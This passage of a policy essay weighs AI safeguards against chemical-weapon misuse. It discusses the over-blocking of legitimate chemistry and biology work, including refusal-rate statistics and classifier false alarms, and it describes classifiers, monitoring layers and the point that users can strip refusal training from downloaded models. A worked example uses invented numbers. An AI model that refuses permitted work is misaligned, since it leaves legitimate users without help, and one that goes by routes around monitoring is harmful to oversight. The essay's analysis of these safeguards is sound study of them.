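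Troubleshooting matters more if people fail because they lack tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a similar distinction between the lower two of its three risk tiers. The lowest tier includes models that give step-by-step guidance, while the next covers models whose help resembles talking to an expert and makes successful troubleshooting possible. But chemists ask about failed reactions every day, and the purpose of such a question is often unclear.

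Beginners have good reasons to want this help too. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), the working group on AI heard from On Demand Pharmaceuticals, an American company whose software can guide people, including non-experts, through making medicines. The company is developing cameras that check whether people are using the right materials. The group's members discussed whether such guidance could be used for harm, and noted that designing the process still takes expertise.

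Requests for help with evading controls are much easier to judge, because honest buyers rarely need to deceive a seller or avoid a licence. A model can tell compliance officers what the rules require without helping anyone break them. Refusing all questions about buying chemicals would also turn away legitimate laboratories, which all have to buy them.

A request for help planning an attack shows intent most clearly when it names a target. Emergency responders are the main people with a legitimate need for something similar, because they have to imagine attacks to prepare for them. A fire service writing a training exercise can wait a day for permission, but a crew at an actual leak needs an answer immediately.

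Requests are easier to interpret in combination. Someone who asks about a poison, then about avoiding a seller's questions, then about a crowded place reveals more than any one of those requests would alone. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* describes filters for an older model that worked on a similar principle. They aimed to stop extended, end-to-end work on a weapon while allowing general scientific discussion and teaching. This avoids blocking most students, but it could miss someone who needs help with only one step.

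### What over-blocking costs

In 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, and narrowed the block later. A classifier, which is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, sent the blocked questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected many false alarms but preferred them to delaying the release by weeks or months.

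In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, and biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in its tests. If the new version still catches everything dangerous that the old one did, at least five in six of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but did not report how many it misses.

The remaining blocks affect chemists. Fable continues to pass toxicology and molecular design questions to the weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional drug development. To show why the line is hard to draw, the company cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers the current Fable 5.2, lists no separate category for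 chemistry but says that blocked chemistry requests also go to Opus 5. The filter therefore limits chemists' work, although Anthropic justifies it mainly by the risk of biological weapons. Chemists usually still get an answer from the weaker model, which hinders them less than a refusal would.

Developers differ widely in how much they block. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 biology research prompts, ranging from harmless to dual-use, and refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three models also failed to refuse a separate set of prompts that the researchers thought every model should refuse, so a low refusal rate isn't always a sign of good judgement.

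SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the models best at refusing dangerous biology questions were worse at answering acceptable ones. Most of their mistakes were on questions close to dangerous knowledge, and few were on plainly harmless biology. If the same is true of chemistry, safeguards would mostly hinder specialists and have little effect on beginning students. There is less evidence for chemistry. Nanowerk (2025) describes SciGuard, a system that consults toxicology data and legal rules before answering. It consistently refused dangerous requests and still helped with legitimate scientific work, but its developers wrote the test, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

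User complaints are a poor measure of how much safeguards hinder legitimate work. In *Safety classifier false-positives breaking basic HVAC engineering tasks*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user blames safety filters for Gemini's failure to work out the best diameter for an air duct. But Gemini replied in Finnish that it was only a language model and did not understand the message, which could be an ordinary malfunction.

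Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users by checking who users are and relaxing the filters for people they trust. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists and plans to add other routes. Such checks favour people with a well-known employer over students or a small town's fire service. They also confirm a person's profession but not their intentions, so the main suspect in the Gujarat ricin plot, a doctor, might well have passed.

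### A choice with invented numbers

Suppose a developer can build only one strong safeguard this year. The safeguard can restrict either technical help, meaning instruction and troubleshooting, or help with acquisition and concealment. The developer's advisers estimate how much each option would cut the risk of a chemical attack that uses the model, and they are 60% confident that materials, rather than know-how, limit chemical attacks. All the numbers are invented.

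| Safeguard | Cut if materials are the limit | Cut if know-how is the limit | Expected cut at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard technical help | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| Guard acquisition help | 30% | 5% | 20% |

The expected cut is the average of the two possible cuts, weighted by how likely each diagnosis is. Safeguards on technical help have an expected cut of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26, compared with 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 for safeguards on acquisition help. The developer should therefore guard technical help first, even though it thinks materials are more likely to be the limit.

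This happens because guarding acquisition help by mistake is worse than guarding technical help by mistake. If the developer guards technical help and materials turn out to be the limit, it gets a 10% cut instead of 30%, a loss of 20 points. If it guards acquisition help and know-how turns out to be the limit, it gets a 5% cut instead of 50%, a loss of 45 points.

The order does reverse if the developer is confident enough about materials. Let p be its confidence that they are the limit. The two options are equal when

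10p + 50(1 − p) = 30p + 5(1 − p)

which gives 45 = 65p, or p ≈ 0.69. Above about 69% confidence, guarding acquisition help comes first. The answer is also sensitive to the estimate of 50%. If guarding technical help would cut the risk by less than 35% when know-how is the limit, then acquisition help comes first even at 60% confidence.

A developer that knew the true limit before choosing would get a 30% cut in the first case and a 50% cut in the second, for an expected cut of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38%. That is 12 percentage points more than the 26% it can expect now. A laboratory trial wouldn't identify the limit with certainty, but it could provide some of that gain.

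The example so far leaves out the legitimate requests that each safeguard blocks, which could change the order. Suppose that guarding technical help blocks four times as many legitimate requests as guarding acquisition help. Guarding acquisition help then reduces risk about three times as much per legitimate request blocked (20 against 26 ÷ 4 = 6.5). A developer limited mainly by how much blocking its users will tolerate should start with acquisition help, and extend the technical safeguard as its classifier becomes more precise. The four-to-one ratio is only a guess, but on this measure the order changes at any ratio above 1.3.

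A developer can usually use both safeguards. If they work independently, together they would leave 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the risk if materials are the limit and 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% if know-how is. The expected cut is about 43%, which is 17 points more than the technical safeguard achieves alone. A narrow rule against helping people evade controls or plan attacks should barely affect honest users, so there is a good case for having it from the start, whether materials or know-how is the limit. It is harder to decide how broadly to block technical help.

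### What the OPCW group proposes

The report by the OPCW working group on AI lists three measures that vendors of chemical planning software could take:

- They could verify users' identity, and where appropriate their employer and purpose, before giving access to advanced features.
- They could screen requests, and block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals.
- They could test a model before release for abilities that would significantly help someone carry out a high-consequence attack.

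The group took these measures largely from a study of biological design tools, and says only that similar approaches may be relevant to chemistry.

Its formal recommendations are mostly for the OPCW itself. One is to keep an up-to-date list of vendors, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and to make those companies aware of the Convention and its risks. The OPCW can't give companies orders, and outreach might not achieve much with a vendor that has decided checks are bad for business. But it might achieve a lot with other vendors, some of whom may never have considered that their product could help make a weapon.

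Another recommendation is to develop indicators of deliberate and accidental misuse, possibly through workshops with experts from member states. The indicators would help national authorities recognise misuse, but vendors are the ones who see how people use the software. The list will therefore do little good unless vendors look for the same signs and report what they find, and someone connects the reports, which nobody did with the warnings about Aum Shinrikyo. A detailed public list would also show plotters what to avoid, which is a reason to share the details only with governments and vendors.

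The group also wants the OPCW to use AI planning tools itself to anticipate new chemical threats. A good screening system would block such work, so the organisation would need an exemption, as toxicologists would. Hotchkiss and Mousannif, in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, describe the group's assessment as purely scientific and technical, and say political decisions are left to the director-general and member states.

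### What developers' policies cover

Among leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI have the 2026 policies that are most explicit about chemical weapons, and both policies aim mainly at catastrophic attacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Because this includes obtaining and using a weapon as well as making one, the threshold applies whether materials or know-how limits attackers.

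For models that cross it, Anthropic promises classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, security against theft of the model, and continuing efforts to find ways around the safeguards before attackers do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the company has committed to these protections whatever its competitors do. Some of its other commitments depend on what rivals do.

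The second threshold covers new kinds of weapon. Here Anthropic does take a side, saying that scarce human expertise is currently the primary barrier. But the threshold applies only to weapons that could cause events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. Poisons don't multiply and spread as a virus does, and no chemical attack has come anywhere near that scale, so in practice the threshold is almost entirely about biology.

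OpenAI's framework defines CBRN risk broadly enough to include the design, acquisition, release and use of weapons. One example it gives of severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Tokyo subway attack, which killed 13 people, would fall short of that death toll, as would nearly every attack in START's data. The middle risk tier covers models that give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 did.

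OpenAI's description of its top tier is less balanced. A model can reach the tier by completing the whole process of making a threat with connected equipment and no human help, but this example covers only biological threats. The OPCW group recommends monitoring the same combination in chemistry. Members who discussed automated laboratories for the OPCW in September 2025 thought that making toxic chemicals still takes substantial human expertise, which limits the immediate risk. The tier's examples are more general, so OpenAI might well include a chemical case, but the policy would be clearer if it listed one.

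OpenAI also has an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which treats biological and chemical capabilities as one category. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company is revising it because a model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks, not because of chemistry. Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, so close monitoring can take a lot of computing power even when it inconveniences no one.

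Smaller attacks fall under ordinary rules for users. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a third-party record of the company's rules, lists bans on making chemical weapons, developing ways to deliver them, and getting around regulatory controls to acquire weapons or precursors. As written, these bans cover every link of the chain model. But a ban only matters if the company can detect violations, and companies have put their strongest detection into catastrophic risks. Someone who planned to poison a few people with an industrial chemical would probably face weaker safeguards than someone who asked about a nerve agent.

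### If materials are the limit

Critics can object that AI safeguards matter little if materials stop most attempts, because a company that blocks chemistry questions would inconvenience chemists and prevent almost no attacks. In the weakest-link model, it would prevent none as long as materials remained the weakest link.

This objection is strong when the attacker plans to misuse an industrial chemical, because site security would do more than any limit on instructions. However, the two kinds of protection don't compete for the same money. If Anthropic spent less on classifiers, the United States would not use the savings to restore its chemical site security programme. The benefits of the safeguards therefore only have to outweigh the developer's effort and the inconvenience to users.

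One reply is that safeguards also help with detection. In the first invented example of the chain model, the overall chance of success was 0.01. If monitoring conversations cuts the chance of staying concealed from 0.5 to 0.4, the overall chance falls by a fifth, to 0.008, even if materials are as scarce as before and the model's refusals haven't limited anyone's know-how. A plotter who can't get materials may also keep asking the model for help with them, often before any seller has seen an order.

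Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still lists, have four layers. Access controls decide who gets which protections, fast classifiers check requests and answers as they happen, slower monitoring looks at conversations more closely, and a response team deals with new ways of tricking the model. The first two layers mainly limit the help people get. Monitoring can still reveal a plotter after the classifiers have missed something, but only if the company follows up and tells the authorities when it should.

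Blocking requests can even make plots harder to detect. A plotter who is refused may switch to an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company can see the conversation and the original safeguard no longer limits what the plotter learns. This is a reason to monitor some ambiguous requests without refusing them, but not to help someone whose harmful purpose is already clear.

A second reply is that materials may not be the limit. Even someone who is 60% confident that they are accepts a 40% chance of being wrong, and in the worked example, that was enough to put safeguards against technical help first. The limit may also differ between attackers. A chemist with a well-stocked laboratory already has the materials that a teenager with a chatbot lacks.

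The diagnosis can also go out of date. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, but that such barriers are "not absolute". They aren't absolute in chemistry either, where the United States has let its site security rules lapse and the OPCW is running out of money. If materials become easier to get, know-how is more likely to become the next limit, and a developer without technical safeguards would need time to build them. Even refining an existing classifier took Anthropic several weeks.

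Both replies apply mainly to models that a company runs on its own computers. Once anyone can download a capable model, its developer can no longer monitor how people use it, and users can often undo its training to refuse. Stopping plots that use such models would depend mostly on controls on materials and on alert sellers, even if lack of know-how had limited attackers before.
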